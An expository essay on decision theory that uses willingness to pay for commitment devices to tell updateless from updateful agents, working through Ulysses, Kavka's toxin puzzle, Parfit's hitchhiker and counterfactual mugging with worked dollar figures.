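# Willingness to pay for commitment devices as evidence of how an agent decides

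## Updating, planning and the value of binding oneself

A commitment device is an option an agent takes now that removes or penalises some of its own later choices. A worker uses one when signing up for automatic deposits into a retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawal. Ulysses uses one in Homer's *Odyssey* when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast before the ship passes the sirens. Paying to have fewer options looks odd at first in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. The usual explanation is that the buyer expects to act later against the plan that now looks best, and would rather lose the option of doing so.

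Since 2009, some decision theorists have studied updateless agents, which choose a whole plan from their starting point of view and follow it whatever they later learn. Such an agent should have no reason to pay for a commitment device, which suggests that we could test how an agent decides by offering it one and seeing what it would pay. The test is only as reliable as the calculations behind it, which require a few definitions.

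### Plans and points of view

A decision tree shows the choices an agent may face in sequence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson draw Ulysses's tree with two choice points. At the first, he chooses between being tied to the mast and sailing unrestrained. He reaches the second only if he is unrestrained, and there he chooses between staying with the sirens and sailing home. A policy, or plan, specifies an act for every choice point the agent may reach, so "sail unrestrained, then continue home" is one of his policies. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) uses a fully general version, the comprehensive strategy, which is a function that takes any decision problem (the agent's beliefs, utilities and available acts) and returns one of those acts.

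A policy's ex ante value is its value before the relevant information arrives, and its ex post value is its value afterwards. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1. The policy "look outside, and take the umbrella only if it is raining" is worth −$0.30 ex ante. Ex post, it is worth −$1 to someone who has seen rain and $0 to someone who has seen sun.

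Two rules for ranking acts dominate the literature. Both multiply the utility of each possible outcome by a probability and add the results, but they differ in which probability they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent does the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did the act, holding fixed everything the act cannot affect. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and cigarettes do no harm. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but does not cause it, so EDT may count the cancer against smoking, while CDT does not.

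### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An updateful agent picks the act that is best given what it has observed. Standard CDT and EDT agents are updateful. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looks best from its prior point of view, whatever it has since observed. The entry on updateless decision theory at LessWrong, the forum where the idea took shape, gives a simple example in which Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up.

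Suppose a theft costs Alice $100 and carrying out the threat costs her another $30. Bob is a good judge of character, and he steals with probability 5% from someone who would follow through and 90% from someone who would not. Before Bob decides, the policy of following through is worth 0.05 × (−$130) = −$6.50, and the policy of letting thieves go is worth 0.9 × (−$100) = −$90. If Bob steals, an updateful Alice compares −$100 with −$130 and lets him go, as Bob expected. An updateless Alice goes after him, because following through was the better policy and the theft does not change that.

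McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in compact form. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways the world might go, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements f. It picks the mapping f* with the highest total. Then, on receiving an input X, it returns f*(X). All the expected-utility sums come before any input does.

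An updateless agent still uses evidence, as an input to its policy. Wei Dai (2009), who introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an AI that must state the probability of red before each draw, without replacement, from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored logarithmically for accuracy. The best policy for mapping past draws to predictions is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After a first red ball, the AI's answer drops from 1/2 to 4/9, just as a Bayesian's would. But an updateless agent never discards the branches that did not happen to optimise again over the rest.

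Meacham's own proposal, "cohesive" decision theory, is a closely related idea from academic philosophy. Under it, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do given its initial beliefs and utilities.

A second, older distinction concerns how agents handle their own future departures from a plan. A naive agent fails to foresee them, so a naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, expecting to go home, and stays with the sirens. A sophisticated agent foresees them and plans around them, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent keeps to the plan it has adopted. The standard illustration is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out in full. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a painful but harmless toxin tomorrow afternoon. You receive the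 money before the time for drinking. A resolute agent of the sort that David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend forms the plan, collects the million and then drinks. Kavka's rules forbid external incentives because otherwise anyone who could post a large enough bond, to be forfeited if they didn't drink, would solve the puzzle easily.

Many philosophers find drinking the toxin absurd. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense to describe an agent as choosing against its all-things-considered preferences to follow an old plan. They argue that if the agent cares about honouring its plans, the description of the outcomes should include that concern.

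Resolute and updateless agents often behave alike, but only the resolute agent needs to have made a plan. In the LessWrong account, an updateless agent behaves as though it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never considered. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied describes the attitude as something like cooperating with your past self.

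### The maximum fee

Write V(p) for the ex ante value of a policy p, in dollars, as the agent reckons it when the seller appears. If the agent buys a perfect device at price c, it will carry out the best plan, and its prospects are worth V(best) − c. If it declines, it will carry out whatever plan it expects of itself, and its prospects are worth V(expected). It gains from buying as long as the first figure exceeds the second. The most it would pay is therefore

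F = V(best) − V(expected).

This takes a dollar to matter equally at every level of wealth, and the fee to fall due on every branch.

The second term is the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, which differs between kinds of agent. Suppose that a lawyer offers to hold a large bond, which Alice forfeits if she ever lets a thief off, and that Bob will hear of the bond before he decides whether to rob her. A sophisticated updateful Alice knows that she would let him go without the bond, so she would pay up to −$6.50 − (−$90) = $83.50 for it. A naive updateful Alice expects to follow through anyway and offers zero. Bob predicts her behaviour better than she does, so he is then likely to rob her. Updateless Alice also offers zero, as does resolute Alice if she has made her plan, and both are right to because they would follow through without the bond.

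In most of life the fee is zero for everybody, and it is worth seeing why. Suppose the agent will make one observation, o, and then act. The ex ante value of a policy is

V(p) = Σ P(o) · v(p(o), o),

where P(o) is the chance of making the observation and v(a, o) is the value of doing a after making it. If the chances P(o) are the same whatever the policy, and the payoff after each observation depends only on the act done there, then the sum splits into separate pieces. Maximising the whole means choosing the best act after each observation, which is what an updateful agent does anyway. The umbrella case is like this, and nobody needs a contract to carry an umbrella in the rain. Steele and Stefánsson report a much more general result by the economist Peter Hammond: an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by conditioning can carry out any path through a tree that it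 judged best at the start. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that at each choice point it carries out the plan it judged best beforehand.

So a positive fee needs one of those two assumptions to fail, at least for a well-behaved agent of this kind. Alice's case breaks the first, since her policy affects how likely she is to observe a theft. A case in the LessWrong entry breaks the second. Someone flips a coin, shows an agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that expects its counterpart to say $10 has reason to say $10 as well, so it would pay up to $10 for a device that fixed both answers at $20. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had this flaw, because it ignored the observation but still chose one act at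 a time. Choosing the whole policy at once fixes the flaw and brings the fee back to zero.

Real devices are rarely perfect, and they often bind the agent to something cruder than its best plan. Then the fee is the gain from binding minus the flexibility lost:

F = [V(best) − V(expected)] − [V(best) − V(enforced)].

In the umbrella case, a contract to carry one every day is worth −$1, while looking outside first is worth −$0.30. Binding gains the customer nothing and loses them 70 cents, so the seller would have to pay them to sign. I. J. Good proved, in a theorem Steele and Stefánsson also describe, that an expected-utility maximiser never turns down free evidence that may bear on its decision. A device that fixes the act before the evidence comes in therefore throws away something that can be valuable and is never harmful.

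Alice may still want to buy a bond that reduces her flexibility. Suppose she has a 20% chance of mislaying something, apart from any thefts, and the lawyer's crude bond obliges her to hunt for a thief in that case too, at the usual $30. This adds an expected cost of $6, so her maximum fee falls to $77.50. Meacham allows for "partially binding" acts, which settle what the agent does in some situations and leave the rest of the decision tree unchanged. A better lawyer could write a bond that covered only real thefts, which would bring her maximum fee back to $83.50.

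### What a seller can offer

Talk of binding oneself conflates two abilities that Meacham distinguishes. In the first sense, an agent that can bind itself has extra acts available. Meacham defines these by taking a decision tree and adding to every choice point one new act for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act has the same outcome that following its strategy from that point would have had, so the agent can always skip to the end of a plan. In the second sense, the agent has no extra acts, but it has the willpower to make a plan and always carry it out.

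An agent can pay for a commitment device but not for willpower, because a price attaches to an option in the decision tree, and willpower is a trait of the agent choosing among the options. An agent that already has willpower has nothing to buy, and one that lacks it cannot gain it by choosing an option. Meacham adds that willpower would do nothing for an agent defined by its decision theory. If the agent's plans accord with the theory, it would end up in the same place without willpower. If they violate the theory, it cannot carry them out and still be that kind of agent.

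Derek Parfit, building on Thomas Schelling, imagined a householder who takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that a robber's threats become useless. A pharmacist could in principle sell firmness of purpose the same way. But taking the pill is itself an act with a predictable outcome and a cost, so it falls under the first sense. A trial of willingness to pay therefore measures the demand for extra acts among agents that believe they lack the willpower.

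### From payment to kind of agent

The proposed inference is that an agent that pays for a commitment device is updateful, and one that refuses at every positive price is updateless. A payment favours the updateful hypothesis by the ratio of the probability that an updateful agent would pay in this situation to the probability that an updateless one would. The test can fail if other causes of payment raise the second probability, or if some updateful agents don't pay, which lowers the first.

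Other payments for commitment come from changing preferences. Ulysses wants to be tied to the mast because the song will change what he wants, not because of anything he will learn. The retirement saver has a similar problem, since the pull of future rewards changes as they come closer. Whether updateless choice would save Ulysses from having to pay depends on which utilities it uses. Meacham's main rule judges policies by the agent's initial utilities, so an agent that followed it would sail past the island unbound. He also gives a variant that uses initial beliefs but current utilities. An agent that followed this variant would be updateless about evidence but would still stay with the sirens, so it should pay for the mast beforehand.

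An agent may also pay for a commitment device because it doubts its own follow-through. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth $10 to her, a drunken one −$50 and an evening at home $0, and there is a 60% chance that she drinks if she goes alone. Going alone is then worth −$26, so she stays at home, and she would pay up to $10 for a companion who would keep her sober. An agent that fully accepts updateless choice can reason the same way if its prior includes the chance of a lapse. Meacham concedes that his own rule would send her to the bar, because it ranks strategies by how good it would be to adhere to them. Someone who followed the rule strictly would turn down the companion at any price, which counts against it.

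Other agents run into trouble even though their tastes stay the same and they learn nothing relevant. A sequential money pump is a series of offers, each of which the agent accepts, that together leave it with an avoidable loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. He starts with C and $100, makes three trades at a dollar each, and finishes with C and $97. If he foresaw the whole series, he should pay up to $3 to avoid it.

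Unlike Alex's odd preferences, Eve's are ordinary. In a case that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan offers her half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers within two minutes. She values a whole apple at 1 unit and each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. A device that stopped her after a hundred pieces would leave her with almost 1 unit, so she should pay nearly 10 units for it.

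Eve's payment does distinguish her from an agent that picks policies, since that agent can decide to take the first hundred pieces and then stop without paying. But her problem does not depend on anything she observes along the way. Her payment shows that she chooses one act at a time, which is a broader failing than conditioning on evidence. Agents whose attitudes to risk depart from expected utility are a further complication, because Hammond's result does not cover them. Steele and Stefánsson note that some of these agents may even pay to avoid free evidence.

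The other half of the inference, from refusal to updateless choice, looks even weaker. Naive updateful agents refuse because they don't foresee their own lapse, though they may be the ones who most need the device. An updateful agent that is resolute about plans it has already made will also refuse, though it may go wrong in a situation it never planned for. Some agents have a cheaper alternative. A saver who hates breaking promises can promise a friend to put the money away, and has no use for a paid scheme. A CDT agent counts only what the purchase can cause, so it may refuse a device that arrives too late to influence anyone, while an EDT agent might buy it. And in any tree of the umbrella kind, every expected-utility maximiser refuses. A refusal is evidence of updateless choice only where a sophisticated updateful agent would pay something for that device, in that tree and at that moment.

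## Parfit's hitchhiker and the driver who reads intentions

A sophisticated updateful agent would pay a great deal to bind itself in a case that Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a great reward to take him home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't pay. She can see that he knows this, so he spends the night in the desert.

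Parfit thinks the hitchhiker can't just decide to keep his promise, even though he would gain a lot from deciding to, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. He would have been better off if he were trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him, but he isn't.

Later versions have higher stakes and specific numbers. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller is dying and loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 if the driver leaves him. She wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. She cannot enforce payment once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. This makes her a predictor, a party that forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the payoffs accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars as units of utility, so the value of a life can be compared with a fee.

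### At the cash machine

A CDT agent who has reached the city decides by considering what paying would cause. He has already been rescued, so paying would only cost him $1,000. He would have $1,000,000 if he refused and $999,000 if he paid, so he refuses.

An EDT agent asks what paying would be evidence of. Paying might have been good evidence that the driver would stop, but he is standing in the city and already knows that she did. Given that knowledge, paying is only evidence that he is $1,000 poorer, and he refuses too. (EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, where the agent hasn't yet seen what the predictor did.)

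An updateless agent compares policies by their expected value before the driver came along. Suppose the driver is 99% accurate both about travellers who would pay and about those who wouldn't. The policy of paying on arrival is then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The updateless traveller therefore pays on arrival, even though he is already safe.

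An agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) also pays. It treats its decision as the output of a fixed function and asks which output would give the best results. The driver has in effect run a copy of that function. When the agent, now in the city, imagines refusing, it imagines that the driver's copy also returned "refuse" and that she therefore probably left it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents do not need binding precommitments.

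David Gauthier, the philosopher who defended resolute agents, would consider it rational for the traveller to pay the $1,000. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) takes an agent's aim to be that its life go as well as possible, but questions the natural assumption that its reasons for each act come directly from that aim. MacIntosh (2022) lists among Gauthier's principles a ban on carrying out an intention when the agent can foresee ending up worse off than if it had never formed the intention. Paying easily passes this test, because the traveller who intends to pay, and does, ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, whereas without the intention he would almost certainly have died.

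Carrying out a failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test. If Alice hunts Bob down after he has robbed her, she loses $130, whereas without the intention she would have lost at most $100. So Gauthier's agent would need no device in the desert but would still want the lawyer's bond against thieves. An updateless agent would pay for neither, so we cannot distinguish the two by a refusal in the desert alone.

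Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that was worth acquiring, the second man should keep the coconut and die. An updateless agent would also have to keep it if ignoring threats was the best policy from its prior point of view. Trustworthiness raises a milder form of the same problem, because it helps the traveller while he is negotiating with the driver but only costs him money once he reaches the cash machine.

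Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, they report, accept the mismatch and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time. Neither side seems likely to persuade the other. But the dispute matters less for willingness to pay than one might expect, because both sides agree that the traveller in the desert should want to be someone who will pay. Under Parfit's self-interest theory, the traveller should change his disposition if he can, and Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as costly ways to do so.

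### The price of a contract

Suppose that a notary passes through the desert just before the driver does. She sells a contract that will force the traveller to pay on arrival, and the driver will judge a traveller who has signed it as accurately as any other. Write V for the value of the rescue, c for the payment and q for the probability that the driver forecasts correctly. A sophisticated updateful traveller expects to refuse in the city if he doesn't sign, so his maximum fee is

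F = q(V − c) − (1 − q)V = (2q − 1)V − qc.

With V = $1,000,000, c = $1,000 and q = 0.99, this comes to $980,000 − $990 = $979,010. The updateless traveller expects to pay the driver anyway, so his expected payoff is $989,010 with or without the contract, and his maximum fee is zero.

These figures apply if the fee is due whether or not he survives. If the notary collects only from survivors, the updateful traveller would agree to pay up to $979,010/0.99, or about $988,899. He would also need to be bound to make that payment.

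The driver can be far less than 99% accurate. The fee is positive as long as q exceeds V/(2V − c), which here is about 0.50025, barely above chance, because the rescue is worth a thousand times the payment. A driver who is right 60% of the time still makes the contract worth $199,400 to the hitchhiker. Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, makes the general point that the accuracy needed to make such a game interesting depends on the payoffs.

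The fee the traveller will pay depends on how he expects to choose in the city. Even if he follows an updateless rule when the notary arrives, he might still pay $979,010 if he believes he will have reverted to CDT by the time he reaches the cash machine. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) find the same in a different problem, where an agent pays to avoid a later choice because it expects to use CDT then, whatever rule it uses when it pays.

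### Lies, intentions and acts

The calculation assumes that the driver forecasts what the traveller will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her as detecting lies, which is a slightly different ability. A naive updateful traveller sincerely believes that he will pay, so a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy lets him into the car 99% of the time. In the city, he finds that he would rather keep the money. His prospects are worth $990,000, more than those of anyone who pays. If the driver instead forecasts whether he will actually pay, his prospects are worth only $10,000. He offers nothing for the contract in either case, but he loses by this only when the driver forecasts his action.

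Parfit closed this gap in his original version by assuming that the man would not believe he was going to pay unless it was true.

Barnes distinguishes "behaviour games", in which the large payoff depends on a prediction of what the player will actually do, from "disposition games", in which it depends on a disposition the player has at the time. He classes Parfit's hitchhiker and Kavka's toxin puzzle as disposition games. He argues that agents who accept the orthodox theory of rationality, on which each act should serve the agent's aims, do much better in these games than followers of Gauthier, because they can manipulate their own weakness of will. A hitchhiker who did this would work up a genuine disposition to pay, get the ride, and lose the disposition before reaching the cash machine.

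An agent with this skill would be a problem for anyone using the notary's contract as a test. Without the contract, its expected payoff is $990,000, minus whatever the skill cost to acquire (Barnes concedes that it costs something). Signing would lower that payoff by $990, because the agent would then have to pay $1,000 in the 99% of cases where it gets the ride. It therefore turns the contract down at any price, as an updateless agent does, even though it is updateful.

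The trick fails if the driver directly predicts what the traveller will do, without relying on his present state of mind. Barnes notes that it is easy to turn one kind of game into the other this way. The toxin puzzle would become a behaviour game if the billionaire paid out on a direct prediction of drinking. A tester has to make the same change to the driver for the $979,010 fee to be evidence of how the agent decides.

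### Binding oneself and convincing others

In the next case, the driver cannot tell at all which travellers would pay, and she picks up half of all travellers without a contract. But she recognises a signed contract 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, she takes it for a forgery and drives on.

Without a contract, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $999,000 = $499,500 to a traveller, and a policy of refusing is worth $500,000. The updateless traveller now refuses in the city, just like the updateful one, because his policy no longer affects his chance of getting there. With a contract, either traveller's prospects are worth $989,010, so both would pay up to $489,010 for it.

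A traveller who pays for a binding contract is buying credibility. The usual source for this idea is Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, which includes the example of a householder who takes a drug to defeat a robber. In Parfit's later telling, the robber watches him take the drug and knows what it does. Taking it secretly would protect nobody, and a sugar pill would work just as well if the robber believed in it. The contract in the desert is similar. The traveller wants the driver to think he has bound himself, and he puts up with actually having to pay. A fake contract that convinced her as often as the real one would be worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $500,000 = $490,000, which is $990 more than the real one, because he wouldn't have to pay.

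Most drivers would read intentions better than chance but not perfectly. Let a be the probability that the driver judges correctly whether a traveller with no visible contract would pay, and let her recognise a visible contract 99% of the time, as before. Without the contract, an updateful traveller's expected payoff is (1 − a)V, and an updateless traveller's is the greater of (1 − a)V and a(V − c). The table gives the resulting maximum fees. It also includes a sealed contract, which is just as binding but hidden from the driver, so she still judges the traveller correctly with probability a.

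| Driver's accuracy (a) | Visible contract, updateful | Visible contract, updateless | Sealed contract, updateful | Sealed contract, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $489,010 | $489,010 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $689,010 | $289,710 | $399,300 | $0 |
| 90% | $889,010 | $89,910 | $799,100 | $0 |
| 99% | $979,010 | $0 | $979,010 | $0 |

Even when the driver judges people correctly nine times out of ten, an updateless traveller would pay nearly $90,000 for a contract that he can show her. Paying for a visible contract is therefore poor evidence of updateful choice unless the driver can judge the traveller's decision rule about as reliably as she can read a contract. A sealed contract is a much better test because an updateless traveller never wants one, since it can't convince the driver and he doesn't need to be bound. But this test also depends on the driver's insight. If she is only guessing,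 neither an updateless nor an updateful traveller will pay for a sealed contract.

The driver reads the traveller's rule by working out what it will lead the traveller to do. A driver who simply liked updateless agents, and picked them up regardless of what they would do in the city, would be a different and less interesting case. Barnes considers a host who pays only followers of Gauthier's theory, and says that nothing of philosophical interest follows from their doing well. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that rewarding or punishing agents for their decision procedures as such is unfair, but see nothing unfair in rewarding them based on predictions about what they will do.

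### Travellers who keep their word

Many people with no view on policies would pay the driver because they promised to and because she saved their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these moral overtones explain why some philosophers who would pay her reject the same choice in a puzzle about money in transparent boxes.

Suppose breaking his word would trouble the traveller as much as losing $5,000. Once in the city, he pays the $1,000 because breaking his word would be worse for him. He knows in the desert that he will pay, so if the driver can read his intentions, he has no use for the notary's contract. He is updateful throughout, but he also cares about keeping his word.

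Concern for reputation has a similar effect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by its reputation. The comparison is fair from the driver's side, but the traveller can causally affect his reputation by paying. Suppose future drivers will know whether he paid and will treat him as a payer or a refuser accordingly. A good record is then worth about $979,010 to him the next time he breaks down. Even a CDT agent will willingly pay the $1,000 if he thinks the chance of another breakdown is more than about one in a thousand.

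A tester can rule out reputation by keeping the encounter permanently secret. Conscience is harder to rule out, but raising the driver's price would help to expose it. The traveller with the $5,000 conscience stops paying once she asks for more than $5,000, and from then on he wants the contract. The updateless traveller keeps paying until the price reaches about $989,899, where the two policies are worth the same. The driver could also forecast the traveller's choice without asking him for a promise, and explain what she had done only on arrival. He would then have no promise to keep, though he might still feel that he owed her for the ride.

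## Counterfactual mugging, announced and unannounced

The hitchhiker pays at the cash machine after getting his ride, but the agent who pays in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

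Handing over the money now does you no good. Nesov rules out two indirect benefits by stipulating that you will never see Omega again and that the coin is deterministic. (Otherwise, a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might pay for the sake of counterparts who saw heads.) From your point of view before the toss, however, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

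and the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse on tails, because paying would neither cause nor indicate any benefit they can still get. An updateless agent pays. Paying Omega is harder to defend than paying the driver. Travellers who would pay the driver usually end up far better off than those who wouldn't, but among agents that see tails, those that pay Omega always end up $100 poorer than those that refuse.

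### The price before the toss and after it

Nesov mentions a commitment device that would work if you knew about the game in advance. You could sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you refuse. Any penalty above $100 would do, and you would never have to pay it.

A sophisticated updateful agent expects to refuse to pay Omega without the contract. The contract raises its expected winnings from $0 to $4,950, so it would pay a fee of at most $4,950. At that price, it finishes $5,050 ahead on heads and $5,050 behind on tails. A seller who collected only on heads could charge up to $9,900. An updateless agent expects to pay Omega anyway, so it offers nothing for the contract.

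The updateful agent stops wanting the contract at a point that depends on its decision theory. In a note to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, Omega scans the agent at some point and bases its prediction on the scan. A CDT agent values the contract only before the scan, because afterwards signing can't affect the prediction and has a 50% chance of costing $100. An EDT agent that takes its own signature as evidence of Omega's prediction will still pay $4,950 after the scan, and even after the toss if it hasn't seen the result. Once they have seen tails, both agents would want at least $100 to sign.

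Some updateful agents hand over the $100 without any contract. The same entry points out that CDT and EDT agents can agree with an updateless one if they think they may be the simulation inside Omega's scan. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only on heads, the simulated agent sees tails, and an agent seeing tails thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. Paying earns its real counterpart $10,000 if it is simulated and costs $100 if it is real. An agent that values its counterpart's money as its own therefore values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. It pays if it thinks the probability of being simulated is above 1 in 101. Such an agent has no use for the contract, even though it has conditioned on everything it has seen. A tester can avoid this by using a predictor that doesn't simulate anyone, if the agent believes that such a predictor exists.

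### Notice and surprise

In Nesov's problem you can't sign a commitment before the coin toss, because you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. This distinguishes updateless agents from resolute ones.

If Omega announces the game a day ahead, a resolute agent of the kind Edward McClennen defends sees that paying on tails is the best plan, adopts it, and keeps to it when the coin comes up tails. It has no use for a contract binding it to pay, and it behaves just as an updateless agent would.

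If the mugging is unannounced, the resolute agent has no plan to keep, so it refuses because paying would now only lose it $100. The updateless agent still pays because it needs no earlier plan. Meacham draws the same contrast for his cohesive decision theory, which requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, unlike the proposals of McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman.

| Agent | Maximum fee for the contract, with notice | Pays on tails with notice but no contract | Pays on tails by surprise |
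|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updateful | $0 | No | No |
| Sophisticated updateful | $4,950 | No | No |
| Resolute (McClennen) | $0 | Yes | No |
| Updateless | $0 | Yes | Yes |

Experiments that classify people as resolute cannot separate the bottom two rows if the subjects see the whole decision tree before they start.

One difficulty with a surprise request is that a stranger who says you lost a coin toss you didn't see sounds like a swindler. Let t be the agent's prior probability that someone who tells this story is honest. Swindlers always report tails and never pay out, so the policy of paying is worth t × $4,950 − (1 − t) × $100. This is positive only if t is above about 2%, so an updateless agent with a lower t refuses.

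A tester also needs to know something about an agent's prior before reading much into a refusal. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is the better policy once p exceeds about 33%. Another commenter objected that the chance of No-mega is negligible once Omega is standing in front of you. But an updateless agent still counts the No-mega branches when it ranks policies. If its prior puts No-mega above that threshold, it will refuse Omega just as an updateful agent does.

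### Whether a plan gives a reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that a rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves its concerns, even when that procedure calls for an act that doesn't serve them. In the announced mugging, deciding afresh at each step is worth nothing, while adopting a good plan and keeping to it is worth $4,950. A resolute agent keeps the full $4,950 because it doesn't need the contract, which a sophisticated agent must buy to get the same prospects. A seller with no competitors could charge nearly $4,950 for that contract.

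The objection to McClennen's view is that it ignores the reasons the agent has when it acts. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows the result, its goals haven't changed, and paying won't advance any of them. Its only reason to pay is that it earlier planned to. McClennen can reply that the objector assumes rationality applies to acts rather than plans. That seems fair, but it doesn't give either side the stronger case.

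The objection has more force here than in the cases usually cited to support resolute choice. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who receives $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel, and who will end in agony if he never stops. According to the Encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that he should stop in time, but they don't agree that anyone should drink Kavka's toxin. The self-torturer who sticks to a sensible limit will be glad he did, and the toxin drinker at least already has a million dollars, but the agent that pays Omega on tails has gained nothing from its plan and never will.

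Other defenders of planning may therefore disagree with McClennen. Paying on tails fails Gauthier's test, because it leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had never formed the intention. Bratman wants planners to consider how they will feel once the plan is finished, and to avoid changing plans in ways they will regret. This gives the self-torturer a reason to stick to a plan, but someone who drops the plan on tails is $100 better off and has little to regret. An agent that kept its plans only when they passed tests like these would foresee abandoning this one, and would pay up to $4,950 for the contract. The "resolute" row of the table describes only an agent that keeps any plan that was worth adopting, however the coin lands.

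### Agents that are already bound

Suppose an updateful agent signed Nesov's contract last week. If a second seller now offers it another contract, V(best) and V(expected) are both $4,950, so its maximum fee is zero. On tails, it hands over the $100 to avoid the $1,000 penalty. A tester who arrived this week would see an agent that refuses every commitment device and pays Omega, just as an updateless agent does. The tester could not infer the agent's decision rule from its refusal, because the agent refuses on account of the contract it has already signed.

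A better test for such an agent is to offer to cancel the contract after the coin lands tails. An agent that needs the contract to make it pay Omega would give up to $100 to have it cancelled. An updateless agent that had somehow signed the same contract would pay nothing, because it means to pay Omega anyway. The offer has to come as a surprise, since a contract with a known exit wouldn't bind anyone. The tester could also try a problem the contract doesn't cover, such as a similar game with a die instead of a coin.

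Neither test works as well if the agent has already made a general commitment. Schmied proposes a "great commitment", a resolution to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Anyone who succeeds in making it will pay Omega even if they had not heard of the game beforehand. Schmied thinks people can do this by psychological means, much as telling yourself to get up early can get you out of bed, but he leaves open how well such a resolution would hold when the stakes are life and death.

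The date of the resolution may still affect what the agent does. A commenter on Schmied's essay argues that the resolution would make you updateless only about things you learn afterwards. Suppose an EDT agent learns on Monday that Omega's coin came up tails, makes the great commitment on Tuesday, and meets Omega on Wednesday. On Tuesday, including this coin in the commitment looks like a certain loss of $100, so the agent leaves it out and refuses to pay on Wednesday. An agent that judges policies by a prior from before Monday pays. For a CDT agent, the date that matters is that of Omega's scan. Schmied considers this a negligible problem for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. A tester can use coins whose results the agent already knew when it committed to detect that the commitment began at a particular time. On later coins, the committed agent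 and the updateless one act the same way, and it is hard to say how their rules still differ.

### Paying when no commitment was made

The dispute is purest when the agent never made any commitment, particular or general. Schmied suggests that updateless theorists and their critics have been answering different questions. Decision theory is about which act is rational, while "commitment theory" is about how an agent should constrain its later choices, even if that makes them irrational. On this reading, the case for paying Omega rests on the commitment. Someone who never made one has no evident reason to pay, but has good reason to make one before meeting another Omega. The proposal makes updateless behaviour easier to accept by giving up the claim that the act itself is rational. Schmied offers it as a way to reconcile the two sides but doesn't hold it himself, since he thinks any full justification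 has to address metaphysical questions about things like alternate realities.

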